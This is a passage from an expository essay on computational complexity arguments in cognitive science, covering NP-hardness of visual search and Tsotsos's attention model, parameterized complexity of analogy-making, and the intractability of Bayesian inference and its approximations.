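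Here the belief that reconsidering at every moment takes too much computation led to a component that the researchers could test. They trained versions of the model on about 18 hours of recorded everyday activities, such as making breakfast, then compared the boundaries and categories each version produced for another three and a half hours of recordings with human judgements. The version that relied on uncertainty matched people somewhat better than the one that relied on prediction error. This result is evidence about how people detect a change of event, even if the brain could easily reconsider at every moment.

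## Visual search and the argument for attention

Segmentation researchers assumed that their problem was hard, and a later proof showed that it was easy. In vision research a hardness proof came early, and John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used it to argue for a particular design of the visual system. He studied the difficulty of the task in visual search experiments, where a person looks for a target among other items while researchers measure how response time grows with the number of items. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (Tsotsos, 1989) proves that one version of the task is NP-complete (NP-hard and also a member of NP), while another version takes time proportional to the number of items.

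### Unbounded and bounded search

The two versions differ in how the observer uses the target. Lomas and Tsotsos (1992), in *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior*, quote the definitions from Tsotsos's article *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990). In bounded search, the observer knows the target in advance in a form that limits the search. In unbounded search, the target is unknown or "somehow not used in the execution of the search". An algorithm for unbounded search can check whether a candidate matches the target, but it can't use the target to decide where to look.

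*A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (Rensink, 1989) gives the simplest formal statement of the unbounded version. An algorithm receives a goal image and a test image and must decide whether some set of pixels matches well enough. Each pixel has a correlation (the product of its values in the two images) and a difference (the gap between them). The chosen pixels must reach a minimum total correlation without exceeding a maximum total difference. Without the second condition, choosing every pixel would always give the best result. The chosen pixels don't have to be neighbours, so the algorithm can leave out any that noise or an intervening object has altered.

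Here is an example with images one pixel high and four pixels wide.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in goal image | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Brightness in test image | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Correlation | 32 | 18 | 18 | 3 |
| Difference | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the correlation must be at least 36 and the difference at most 6. Pixels 2 and 3 together have a correlation of exactly 36 and a difference of exactly 6, and no other set meets both conditions. Pixel 1 looks best on its own, but adding pixel 2 or 3 brings the difference to 7, and adding pixel 4 brings the correlation only to 35. An algorithm that starts with the best single pixel therefore fails. Exhaustive search would check 16 sets here and 2¹⁰⁰ for a ten-by-ten-pixel image.

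If the algorithm knows that the target covers two neighbouring pixels, it has only three pairs to check in a strip of four pixels, and n − 1 in a strip of n. In a larger image, a target of known size and shape has at most one position per pixel, so the work again grows linearly with the number of pixels.

### What makes the unbounded version hard

Visual Match has the same form as the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must decide whether some selection of items has at least a given total value without exceeding a given total weight. In Visual Match, pixels replace items, correlation replaces value and difference replaces weight. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so Visual Match is too.

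Tsotsos attributed the hardness solely to the difficulty of predicting which pixels belong to objects. But an exponential number of candidate sets doesn't make a problem hard, as segmentation shows. The proof also relies on the following features, and without any one of them the problem is easy:

- Correlation and difference have separate limits. If the algorithm only had to maximise correlation minus difference, it could judge each pixel by itself and keep those with a positive result.
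- Any set of pixels is a candidate. If the pixels had to form an unbroken run in a strip, there would be only n(n + 1)/2 candidates.
- The numbers can be arbitrarily large. If each pixel has a fixed number of brightness levels, dynamic programming works. The algorithm goes through the pixels one by one and stores the highest correlation reached so far for each possible total difference. The number of possible totals then grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

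The last of these conditions is a problem for Rensink's construction. It represents a value v by v separate measurements at one pixel, each equal to 1, so a 30-digit value would require at least 10²⁹ measurements. The translation is efficient only when the values are small, and the knapsack problem is easy for small values. The theorem still holds if a single measurement can be an enormous number, but photoreceptors and camera pixels distinguish only a limited number of levels.

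### Kube's objection

Paul Kube, a computer scientist in San Diego, stated a related objection in the title of his commentary on the 1990 article: *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*. Kube (1991) cites dynamic programming and fast parallel approximations for the knapsack problem. One simple approximation takes pixels in order of correlation per unit of difference, highest first, and stops when the next one doesn't fit. Its total correlation falls short of the best possible by less than that pixel's correlation. In the four-pixel example it reaches 32 instead of 36, which is a significant gap, but in an image of a million similar pixels the gap would be negligible.

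Tsotsos replied to Kube in *Is complexity theory appropriate for analyzing biological systems?* (1991) and returned to the exchange in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017). Tsotsos accepts that the efficient solutions are valid, but argues that they depend on elements with no biological counterpart and that their running times don't resemble human performance. The 2017 article admits that excluding algorithms on such grounds is a "non-standard use of complexity theory".

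This reply loses the main advantage of a hardness proof, which is that the proof covers every possible algorithm. A survey of known solutions can show that each of them is unlike a brain, but there may be another efficient solution that is like one. Kube's objection therefore still holds for the theorem, and the remaining argument is a biological one about which algorithms neurons could carry out.

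### From the two theorems to attention

Tsotsos called the results "the strongest possible evidence" against purely bottom-up accounts of vision in its full generality. In a bottom-up account, vision relies only on the image, not on the viewer's task or knowledge. David Marr had excluded task and knowledge from the early stages of vision, but only for the first 160 milliseconds and for objects that stand out clearly from their background.

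The argument for attention also relies on experiments. When people know the target, their search times grow linearly with the number of items, as in the bounded version. Tsotsos inferred from this in 1990 that attention guided by the target plays an important role. Linear search times fit this explanation, but they don't rule out a bottom-up process that considers only compact regions, since that would also avoid exponential growth.

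Lomas and Tsotsos also looked for support in animal behaviour. In 1971 Marian Dawkins gave chicks coloured rice grains on a background of stones. When the grains and stones were the same colour, most chicks at first failed to find the grains, even though they were almost certainly looking at them. They improved with experience. Lomas and Tsotsos treat the chicks' first attempts as unbounded search and their later ones as bounded search. Dawkins's experiments are good evidence that learning what to look for changes what an animal detects. But she didn't measure how search time grows with the size of the scene, so her results don't show that the inexperienced chicks faced an intractable problem.

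### Designing a visual system that fits in a brain

The theorems rule out an unrestricted search but don't specify what should replace it. For that, Tsotsos began with the cost of exhaustive search and reduced it step by step. An image has P locations and M features, such as colour and orientation. There are 2ᴾ sets of locations and 2ᴹ sets of features, and comparing a candidate takes up to P² steps, which gives

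P² × 2ᴾ × 2ᴹ.

Four design decisions reduce the search. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it. Limiting receptive fields to compact regions, of any size and at any location, reduces their number from 2ᴾ to about P¹·⁵. Arranging the neurons in a pyramid, where each layer represents the image with fewer locations than the layer below, lets the system start the search at the small top layer. Attention further restricts the search to relevant features and to part of the image.

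The following table applies these decisions to an invented image with 10,000 locations and ten features.

| Design decision | Groups of locations | Sets of features | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exhaustive search) | 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1,024 | a 3,014-digit number |
| Compact receptive fields | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 1 billion |
| Pyramid with 400 locations at the top | 8,000 | 1,024 | 8 million |
| Attention to two features | 8,000 | 4 | 32,000 |
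| Attention to a region with 100 receptive fields | 100 | 4 | 400 |

Compact receptive fields stop the number of groups from growing exponentially with the number of locations, before attention is applied. A pyramid without them would still leave 2⁴⁰⁰ groups. Attention reduces the remaining candidates by a factor of about 20,000. This is valuable, but only as a saving in time and hardware, like the length limits in segmentation. The exponential term for features remains, but it stays small when there are few features.

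Compact receptive fields also have the drawback of missing targets whose parts are scattered, such as constellations. Tsotsos suggests that the visual system handles these by trying more computationally demanding strategies one after another. The 2017 article acknowledges that the starting formula describes brute-force search and isn't a provable bound on the problem, so the design argument doesn't follow from the NP-completeness theorem.

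### Selective tuning

A pyramid saves work but mixes signals. A neuron near the top responds to a large part of the image, so its response to a face also depends on whatever surrounds the face. Signals from two nearby objects spread upwards and overlap, and the top layer loses their exact positions. Selective tuning, a model that Tsotsos and collaborators have developed since the late 1980s, uses attention to undo this damage. It works in stages:

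1. Before the image appears, the task prepares the network by suppressing irrelevant locations or features.
2. The image passes upwards through the layers once. For a simple task, such as deciding whether a picture contains an animal, this can be enough.
3. If the task requires detail, the model selects the strongest response at the top and traces it back down to the part of the image that caused it. On the way, it suppresses the competing signals around the selected object.
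4. The image passes upwards again with less interference. The model can repeat the cycle for another object.

The downward search in the third stage matters because an upward search that follows the strongest local signal at each layer may miss the neuron that responds most strongly at the top. The downward search starts from that neuron, and every connection it can follow leads to something within the neuron's receptive field.

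The model predicted in 1988 that attending to an object suppresses the area around it. Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued in 1990 that brains couldn't do this, but many experiments have since confirmed it. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* lists other successful predictions, including that attention affects higher visual areas before lower ones. These successes are the best evidence for the model. They support its account of how a pyramid resolves interference, which would be just as useful if visual matching were easy.

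Roboticists have also used the hardness result to justify attention. *Integrating Three Mechanisms of Visual Attention for Active Visual Search* (2017) cites it as a reason a mobile robot can't look from every possible viewpoint, and tests a search method that combines three forms of attention. Knowing the target doesn't make the problem tractable for a robot, though. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) reports a proof by Ye and Tsotsos that it is NP-hard to choose the actions most likely to find a target within a limited budget.

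### Would parallel hardware help?

Parallel processing in the brain, a common objection to hardness arguments, does little to make exponential search feasible. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and if each were a separate processor, together they could do 10¹¹ times as much work as one. Because 10¹¹ is about 2³⁶·⁵, they would extend the manageable input for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps by only about 36 items. Searching every set of pixels in a ten-by-ten image would still take 400 years with 10¹¹ computers that each perform a billion steps per second, and 400 million years with the same number of neurons that each perform a thousand. Rensink likewise concluded that no realistic amount of parallel computation makes unbounded search fast.

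Parallel hardware makes a great difference to tractable problems. If a method takes n² steps and the work divides evenly, 10¹¹ processors can handle an input about 300,000 times as long as one processor can in the same time.

Even a polynomial running time can be far too slow for vision. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard estimated that people complete complex behaviours in fewer than 100 successive neural steps. With 10¹¹ neurons, that allows at most 10¹³ operations. Leaving features aside, Tsotsos's formula with compact receptive fields gives P³·⁵ operations for P locations, which reaches this limit at about 5,000 locations, or a 72-by-72 image. Such estimates justify pyramids and attention better than NP-completeness does, because they apply whether or not the underlying problem is hard.

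### Are the hardest images relevant?

The other general objection is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the images that people see may be much easier. Researchers have tested this with line drawings of flat-faced solid objects. An algorithm interprets such a drawing by labelling each line as a convex edge, a concave edge or an outline. Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1985 that deciding whether a consistent labelling exists is NP-complete. They also found that the problem is tractable if all edges run in three perpendicular directions, as in a scene made of building blocks, and suggested that natural scenes might be easy on average.

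*Random Polyhedral Scenes* (Solbach, Voland and colleagues, 2018) describes how Parodi, Tsotsos and others tested this suggestion in 1998. They generated random scenes, turned them into drawings and measured how long different methods took to find a labelling. The median time grew exponentially for a blind search that tried labels and backtracked, but linearly with the number of junctions (the points where lines meet) when knowledge of the domain guided the search.

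Solbach and colleagues conclude that knowledge turns an exponential problem into a linear one in the typical case, as it does in the worst case. However, the experiment seems to me to favour the objection, because a fast method succeeded on typical drawings.

Blind search is slow because of its method, and the speed of the guided search shows that typical drawings are easy. Solbach and colleagues themselves note that difficult combinations of lines rarely arise in random scenes. The guided search also used general knowledge about solid objects, which could have been built into a bottom-up system, rather than knowledge of a particular target.

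The usual reply to the worst-case objection is that if a model's hard inputs never occur, or people fail on them, the model is too broad and needs restricting. This reply is sound, and it means that a hardness proof is still a useful test of the model. But it doesn't justify the inference from hardness to attention, because some other restriction, such as the compactness of objects, may make everyday images easy.

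Tsotsos answers that a general solution for vision must apply to all images that people can tell apart. Theo Pavlidis has estimated that there are at least 5³⁶ of these, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵. That figure shows how varied images are, but not how many of them are hard.

### The argument since 2021

*On the Control of Attentional Processes in Vision* (Tsotsos, Abid and colleagues, 2021) puts less weight on attention as a filter and more on choosing the right method for each task. Recognising a face in a portrait may take one glance, but finding a daughter among a hundred girls in identical dance clothes takes a series of eye movements, each lasting about a quarter of a second, and perhaps a walk around the room. Tsotsos and colleagues propose that the brain divides the general problem of vision into smaller ones, each with its own method, and that an executive controller selects a method, monitors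 it and replaces it if it fails.

They compare this with colouring a map so that neighbouring regions differ, which is easy with two colours but hard for an arbitrary number. However, if a finite set of fast methods covered every case, and the controller could always pick the right one quickly, the whole system would be a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. Some cases must therefore remain slow or unsolved under the proposal. Tsotsos had accepted this in 1989, concluding that vision has to sacrifice generality.

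To illustrate intractability, Tsotsos and colleagues imagine someone looking for six stars that form a hexagon with equal sides. They calculate that a thousand stars contain 5.0 × 10¹³⁴ groups of six, but the correct number is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a billion groups per second would finish in 16 days. The number of groups of a fixed size grows only polynomially with the number of stars, so this search is tractable, though it would take a person far too long.

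The 2021 paper also removes much of the original paradox. People only process images the size of a retina, so the brain doesn't need a method that works for images of unlimited size. Faster processors have similarly let artificial networks handle larger images, though the difficulty still grows with image size in the same way.

Recent work on machine vision makes a case for repeated looking that doesn't depend on computational hardness. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 17 tasks for AI models, based on counting many objects, tracing curves and comparing fine details, for which a single glance is unlikely to be enough. Tracing a curve through a tangle is computationally easy, since the work grows with the length of the curve, but people still do it by moving their attention along the curve.

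## Analogy and the search for what makes a problem hard

Tsotsos's proof shows that unrestricted visual search is hard, but it doesn't show which restriction makes everyday vision manageable. Researchers who study analogy, the ability to notice that two unlike things share a structure, answer this kind of question by listing the features of the input that might cause the difficulty. They then prove for each feature whether keeping it small would make the problem manageable.

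### The solar system and the atom

Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* that an analogy carries relations from a familiar domain (the base) to another (the target), but not the properties of individual objects. Her main example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. A simplified version of her theory describes each domain as a set of objects and a set of statements about them.

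| | Solar system (base) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | sun, planet | nucleus, electron |
| Relations between objects | attracts(sun, planet) | attracts(nucleus, electron) |
| | more massive than(sun, planet) | more massive than(nucleus, electron) |
| | revolves around(planet, sun) | revolves around(electron, nucleus) |
| | hotter than(sun, planet) | |
| Relation between relations | causes[attracts(sun, planet), revolves around(planet, sun)] | |
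| Property of an object | yellow(sun) | |

The best mapping pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. Each item can have at most one match, and two statements can be matched only if they use the same relation and the things they relate are also matched, in the same roles. This mapping matches three relations, while pairing the sun with the electron would match none.

Gentner's systematicity principle says that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. A hearer may therefore infer that attraction causes the electron to revolve, because the causal statement connects two relations that already match. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is hotter than the electron, because heat is not part of that system. As a computational-level model, the theory takes two structures as input and outputs the highest-scoring consistent mapping, where nested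 statements such as the causal one count for more.

### Why the best mapping is hard to find

Two structures with six items each allow 13,327 one-to-one pairings, including those that leave some items out. With 18 items each, van Rooij and colleagues note, there are more pairings than seconds since the birth of the universe. As segmentation shows, a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard, so the claim that analogy is hard needs a proof.

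In *What Does (and Doesn't) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy*, Wareham, Evans and van Rooij (2011) show that finding the best analogy is NP-hard by translating the clique problem into it. Suppose the base describes 300 people who are all friends with one another, using 300 objects and 44,850 statements of the form "friends(x, y)". The target describes the users of a social network and their friendships in the same way. A mapping can match all 44,850 statements if and only if the network contains 300 mutual friends. A fast method for finding the best analogy would therefore also find cliques quickly.

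The problem is hard because the choices constrain each other. Choosing a user as a partner for one of the 300 people limits who can be a partner for the others. In segmentation, by contrast, a word's score didn't depend on how the listener had divided the sounds before it.

### What modellers suspected

Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. In 1989 they reported that it ran more slowly on an analogy between a composer and a general than on the atom analogy, although the larger structure had 11 items in both cases. The composer example is "flat", meaning that it has statements about objects but none about other statements. They suspected that flatness slowed the program, and suggested that performance depended more on representation and repetitiveness than on size.

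Van Rooij and colleagues tested these conjectures in 2008, along with one based on memory research. Graeme Halford and co-authors had argued in 1998 that working memory limits how many things a single relation can connect in a person's mind. If so, that limit might also keep analogies manageable.

### Testing the suspects

The method begins with a list of parameters, taken from the theory's representations and from modellers' conjectures. For each set of parameters, the researcher tries to prove either that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, so that keeping those parameters small is enough to make it tractable, or that it isn't. To prove that it isn't, the researcher reduces a W[1]-hard problem, such as clique, to the problem being studied. The reduction must also keep the parameters of the problem being studied below a limit that depends only on the parameters of the W[1]-hard problem.

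One proof can settle many cases. If keeping four parameters small doesn't make the problem tractable, keeping only some of them small won't either, and any set that is enough to make it tractable remains enough when more parameters are added. Van Rooij and colleagues call a set a "source of complexity" if it is enough and no parameter can be removed from it. The last step is to predict that people should find good analogies quickly in situations where those parameters are small.

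The table gives the results from both papers and the value of each parameter in the two examples. Where the base and target differ, it shows the larger value.

| Parameter | Atom | Composer | Enough if small? | How this compares with expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (levels of nesting) | 4 | 1 | No | Height was suspected only as part of flatness |
| Flatness (items divided by height) | 3 | 11 | No | Contradicts the 1989 conjecture |
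| Repetition (uses of the same relation name) | 2 | 3 | No | Contradicts the 1989 conjecture, if this is what repetitiveness meant |
| Number of things one relation connects | 2 | 2 | No | The memory limit doesn't solve the problem |
| Statements contained in other statements | 7 | 0 | No | Included for completeness |
| Top-level statements | 3 | 5 | No | A plausible explanation of the composer example fails |
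| Different relation names | 7 | 3 | No, but yes together with repetition | New in 2011 |
| Items in the smaller structure | 9 | 11 | No | One small structure isn't enough |
| Items in the larger structure | 11 | 11 | Yes | Trivial, since the whole input is then small |
| All statements | 9 | 5 | Yes | Included for completeness; proved in 2011 |
| Objects | 2 | 6 | Yes | Confirms a candidate that van Rooij and colleagues added |

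Most of the negative results follow from simple constructions. In the clique translation, every relation connects two objects and nothing is nested, yet the problem is hard. Flatness does not explain the difficulty, because adding deeply nested, irrelevant statements to a hard input makes it less flat but no easier. Repeated relation names do not explain it either, because Tony Veale and Mark Keane published a proof in 1997 that the problem is hard even when every relation name occurs only once in each structure. Each statement then has only one possible partner, but it is still hard to choose the pairs that match the objects consistently.

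The printed results for top-level statements need a correction. The 2008 paper says that the problem stays hard even if the number of top-level statements, the height, the number of things per relation, the total number of statements and the size of the smaller structure are all small. Wareham and colleagues later removed the total number of statements from that list, calling it a typing error. The remaining list can't be right either, because r top-level statements with height h and at most a things per relation can involve at most r × aʰ objects. If all three numbers are small, there are few objects, and the problem is easy by the paper's own positive result. A small number of top-level statements is still not enough by itself to make the problem easy, because a single long "and" can join all the statements of a hard input into one top-level statement.

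### What a small number of objects achieves

If there are few objects, an algorithm can try every way of pairing the objects in the base with those in the target. For each pairing, it can quickly check which statements about the paired objects match, then which statements about those statements match, and so on. The part of the running time that grows explosively depends only on the number of objects.

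Suppose each structure has n items in total and building and scoring one mapping takes n² steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the times are as follows.

| Objects in each structure | Ways to pair them | Time for 100 items | Time for 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.28 milliseconds |
| 6 | 13,327 | 0.13 seconds | 0.53 seconds |
| 10 | 235 million | 39 minutes | 2.6 hours |
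| 15 | 307 trillion | 97 years | 389 years |

Doubling the number of items only quadruples the time, but increasing the number of objects from six to ten multiplies it by about 17,600. A method that ignored the distinction and tried every pairing of all 100 items would have to check a 166-digit number of candidates.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the number of objects gives a "parsimonious" explanation of why the composer analogy is harder than the atom analogy, since it has six objects instead of two. This goes further than their theorem, which shows that the problem is easy with few objects but not that it is hard with many. The 2011 result on statements suggests that the composer analogy is the easier one, because its structures have five statements each and the solar system has nine. Three of the five statements use the relation "part of" and the other two each use a different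 relation, so there are only six ways to match all five by name. The composer analogy is therefore a tiny problem for any method that starts with the statements, and the slow running time in 1989 was due more to the program than to the analogy.

### From finding an analogy to solving a problem

People often use analogies to solve new problems. In a classic experiment, participants are asked how to destroy a tumour with rays, when a beam strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. Some think of a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers across several weak bridges at once, and propose aiming several weak beams so that they meet at the tumour.

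Wareham and colleagues divide solving a problem by analogy into three steps: retrieving a useful example from memory, mapping it onto the new problem, and transferring the relevant part of the solution. Experts are better than most people at retrieving examples that share the problem's structure rather than its superficial details. In 2009, Gentner, Forbus and two co-authors attributed improved retrieval to small, abstract schemas, such as "converge from several directions", which omit details like soldiers and bridges.

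The proofs show that this explanation is partly right but omits an assumption. Retrieval is still intractable if only the stored examples are small or only the new problem is small, even with just two examples in memory. It becomes tractable if, in addition, no relation name occurs often. If a schema has ten statements and no name occurs more than three times in the other structure, at most 30 of that structure's statements can match anything in the schema, however large the structure is. Retrieval is also tractable if both structures have few objects or few statements.

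For the third step, transfer, Falkenhainer pointed out in 1989 that the highest-scoring mapping may not transfer the most useful information. Wareham and colleagues therefore define a version in which the solver chooses the mapping and the inferences together, but it is also intractable. They could show that having few objects makes it tractable only when few statements in the old example are relevant to the goal. They consider it more promising to assume that the new problem is small and has little repetition, because a remembered example with its full solution is unlikely to be small.

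### Do real analogies have few objects?

A researcher could estimate how many objects people represent when they draw an analogy by asking them to describe both sides and counting the objects they mention. But a description may omit objects that a person represents or include some that play no part in the comparison.

A thesis at Radboud University, *Why is a raven like a writing desk* (2015), instead varied the number of objects in an experiment. Participants identified corresponding squares on opposite sides of a divided screen. With more squares, they took longer and found less optimal mappings, as predicted. This supports the theory only weakly, since almost any account of matching predicts that more items take more time. A stronger test would compare adding objects with adding only relations among the same objects. If the number of objects is what makes the problem hard, adding objects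 should impair performance much more than adding relations.

The best available counts come from computer models. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) lists the sizes of the descriptions that the Structure-Mapping Engine compared in five projects. Geometric puzzles had 2.5 objects on average, stories about moral dilemmas had 16, and physics problems had 32, with a maximum of 71. With 16 objects on each side, a computer that tried a billion ways of pairing them per second would need 72 days to try them all, even if building each mapping took no time. The descriptions can also contain many statements, with an average of 87 relations in the physics problems. Software and an examination company produced many of these descriptions, and Forbus and colleagues accept that they may be two or three times larger than necessary, so they are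 only a rough guide to what people have in mind.

If the counts are roughly right, a small number of objects can explain how people solve visual puzzles but not how they use a worked example in physics. Defenders of the model would then have to find another small parameter, such as repetition combined with a small new problem. If they found none, and people still handled such analogies quickly, the theory would be wrong about what people compute in those cases. It would then apply only to small analogies, which would narrow it considerably, since Gentner introduced it to explain comparisons between whole domains of knowledge.

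### Greedy matching

The first versions of Forbus and Gentner's engine tried every consistent combination of matches. In 1990, Forbus and Oblinger's *Making SME greedy and pragmatic* criticised this as psychologically implausible and inefficient. The current engine still begins by pairing statements that use the same relation and grouping the pairs into consistent clusters. It then takes the highest-scoring cluster and keeps adding the next best one that doesn't conflict with those already chosen, until no more fit. This takes time proportional to n² log n, or about ten million steps for a thousand items.

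The shortcut usually works. In a test of 56 analogies, it found the same best mapping as exhaustive search in 52. Forbus and colleagues also report a 2013 study by Tijl Grootswagers, in which a greedy method matched the best score in 87.5% of artificial cases and 99.89% of comparisons between plays. They explain that large descriptions typically produce a few big clusters and many small ones, so only the first few choices matter. The method fails when many large clusters conflict. It would also fail if one cluster worth 10 points ruled out three compatible clusters worth 4 points each, though Forbus and colleagues haven't seen this in natural descriptions.

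Forbus and colleagues reject the exact algorithms based on the number of objects or statements because their running times grow factorially. This objection is fair for physics problems, but not for a puzzle with three objects. Their explanation of why greedy matching succeeds is also a claim about which inputs occur. A complexity theorist could turn it into a parameter, such as the number of large conflicting clusters, and try to prove that the problem is tractable when that number is small. They also speculate that human representations may be organised so that each addition to a mapping contributes less than the one before. Such diminishing returns alone wouldn't make greedy matching optimal, since some NP-hard problems have them too.

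Greedy matching avoids the hardness result because it doesn't always find the best mapping. Forbus and colleagues say they traded optimality for performance. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find the best mapping for every input, so the engine must sometimes give a different answer from the 1983 theory, if that theory is read as claiming that people find the best mapping. Evidence for one then isn't automatically evidence for the other. For example, the engine correctly predicted that people are faster to name a difference between two things when they are similar, but faster to recognise that two things differ when they are dissimilar. This supports its account of the order in which people match and combine, but doesn't show whether they find the best mapping. To find out, psychologists would need to give people analogies like the four on which greedy and exhaustive matching disagreed, and see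 which answer they choose.

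## Bayesian inference and the appeal to approximation

The current Structure-Mapping Engine is fast because it accepts mappings that are sometimes not the best. Many researchers who model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference rely on a more general version of this idea. They grant that the exact computation is intractable but reply that the mind only approximates it. They are therefore making another assumption about feasibility, that approximating is easier than computing exactly.

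A Bayesian model starts with assumptions about how likely various causes are and which effects they tend to produce. It uses Bayes' rule to infer the causes of observed effects. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij) mentions successful models of this kind for vision, language learning, movement and judging what other people want.

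### A lamp that stays dark

Suppose a woman comes home and her hall lamp doesn't work. There may be a power cut, or the bulb may have burnt out. She also notices that her neighbours' windows are dark. The probabilities in this example are invented:

- A power cut has a probability of 10%.
- A burnt-out bulb has a probability of 20%, whether or not there is a power cut.
- The lamp stays dark if either cause is present, and otherwise works.
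- The neighbours' windows are dark with a probability of 90% in a power cut and 30% otherwise, since the neighbours may be out.

A Bayesian network represents such a situation as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The simplest way to find out what probably happened is to list all combinations of causes.

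| Power cut | Bulb burnt out | Probability beforehand | Probability of both observations | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 50% |
| no | yes | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 37.5% |
| yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 12.5% |
| no | no | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.144. The probability of a power cut is now 62.5%, the sum of the two rows that include one. The most probable explanation is a power cut with a working bulb, at 50%. Some models of the mind compute a probability, and others compute the most probable explanation.

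Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows, so with sixty causes, a computer that processes a billion rows per second needs 36 years to go through them all. As with segmentation, the number of rows doesn't prove that the problem is hard. If the variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a program can compute the second probability from the first, the third from the second, and so on, without listing any combinations.

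### How a network can encode a logic problem

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the problem is hard because a network can encode any satisfiability problem, such as 3-SAT. The student exercise *Investigate the complexity of exact inference* outlines the construction, in which each proposition in the formula becomes a variable that is true with probability one half. Each clause becomes a variable that is true exactly when the clause holds, and a final variable is true exactly when all the clauses hold.

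In the formula "(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z)", each clause rules out a different one of the eight ways to assign true or false to x, y and z. The network's final variable is therefore true with probability 6/8. For any formula, this probability is the share of assignments that make the formula true, so it is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for computing such probabilities would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The network has to combine the clauses two at a time because a variable with a hundred direct causes would need a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

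### Approximating a probability

Whether approximation helps depends on how the error is measured and whether there is evidence to take into account. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* sorts the known results by these two factors.

When no evidence has been observed, a program can easily estimate a probability to within one percentage point. It simulates the network from causes to effects many times and counts how often the event occurs. About 18,500 runs are enough for 95% confidence, however large the network is. But guaranteeing an estimate within a given percentage of the true value is NP-hard, because the program would have to distinguish a tiny probability from zero. In the logic network, the probability is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

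Most perception and reasoning starts from evidence, and in that case even the looser guarantee is computationally infeasible. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability given evidence with any guaranteed error below 50 percentage points. A program that always answers "50%" is never wrong by more than 50 points, so it is NP-hard to guarantee anything better than that program does. The result holds even if there is only one observation and no variable has more than three direct causes.

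The logic network shows why a rough estimate would be powerful. Suppose the evidence is that the whole formula is true, and a program estimates the probability that x is true. If the estimate is at least 50%, the real probability must be above zero, so some solution has x true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability must be below 100%, so some solution has x false. Either way, the program can fix x at that value and move on to y. After one estimate per proposition, it has a complete assignment, which is easy to check. If the formula has no solution, the check fails.

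Allowing the program to be wrong occasionally doesn't help. Huggins reports that no fast randomised algorithm can achieve either kind of accuracy with high probability unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few theorists expect.

### Approximating the best explanation

An explanation can be "approximately right" in at least three senses. It can be close to the best explanation in probability, it can largely agree with it about the causes, or it can come from a method that finds exactly the best explanation with high probability but not certainty. The first two senses can diverge. In the lamp example, "no power cut, burnt-out bulb" is three quarters as probable as the best explanation but gets both causes wrong, while "power cut and burnt-out bulb" gets one cause right but is only a quarter as probable.

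None of these makes the general problem tractable. Kwisthout and colleagues cite proofs that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum, or one that reaches any fixed probability between 0 and 1. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, add that it is NP-hard to find one that resembles the best explanation, or even one that is guaranteed to be possible. The logic network shows why the last result holds, because if the evidence is that the formula is true, every possible explanation is a solution to the formula.

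For the third meaning, van Rooij and colleagues report that, under an assumption about randomised algorithms that most theorists accept, no efficient algorithm finds the exact answer to an NP-hard problem with high probability on every input.

These results seem to conflict with the experience of modellers, whose approximation programs often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these models, like other intractable ones, cover a much wider range of inputs than the programs handle well.

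### Sampling and unlikely evidence

The simplest way to include evidence in a simulation is rejection sampling, which discards every run that doesn't match the evidence. In the lamp example, the evidence has a probability of 14.4%, so the method keeps about one run in seven.

Suppose the woman instead observes thirty independent details, each with a probability of one half. The evidence then has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, so the program needs about a billion runs to get one match. A computer that performs a billion runs per second needs five and a half hours to collect 18,500 matches. With ten more details, it needs almost eight months. Real scenes contain far more than forty details, so any exact description of what a person sees is extremely improbable.

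Researchers who propose that the mind works by sampling usually assume better methods. One common type starts from an explanation that fits the evidence and repeatedly redraws one variable at a time, so it wastes no runs on mismatches. But it can get stuck. Suppose power cuts and burnt-out bulbs each had a probability of one in a thousand. A program that started with "power cut, working bulb" could reach "no power cut, burnt-out bulb" only by passing through "power cut, burnt-out bulb", and it would have to redraw the bulb's state about a thousand times, on average, to take that first step.

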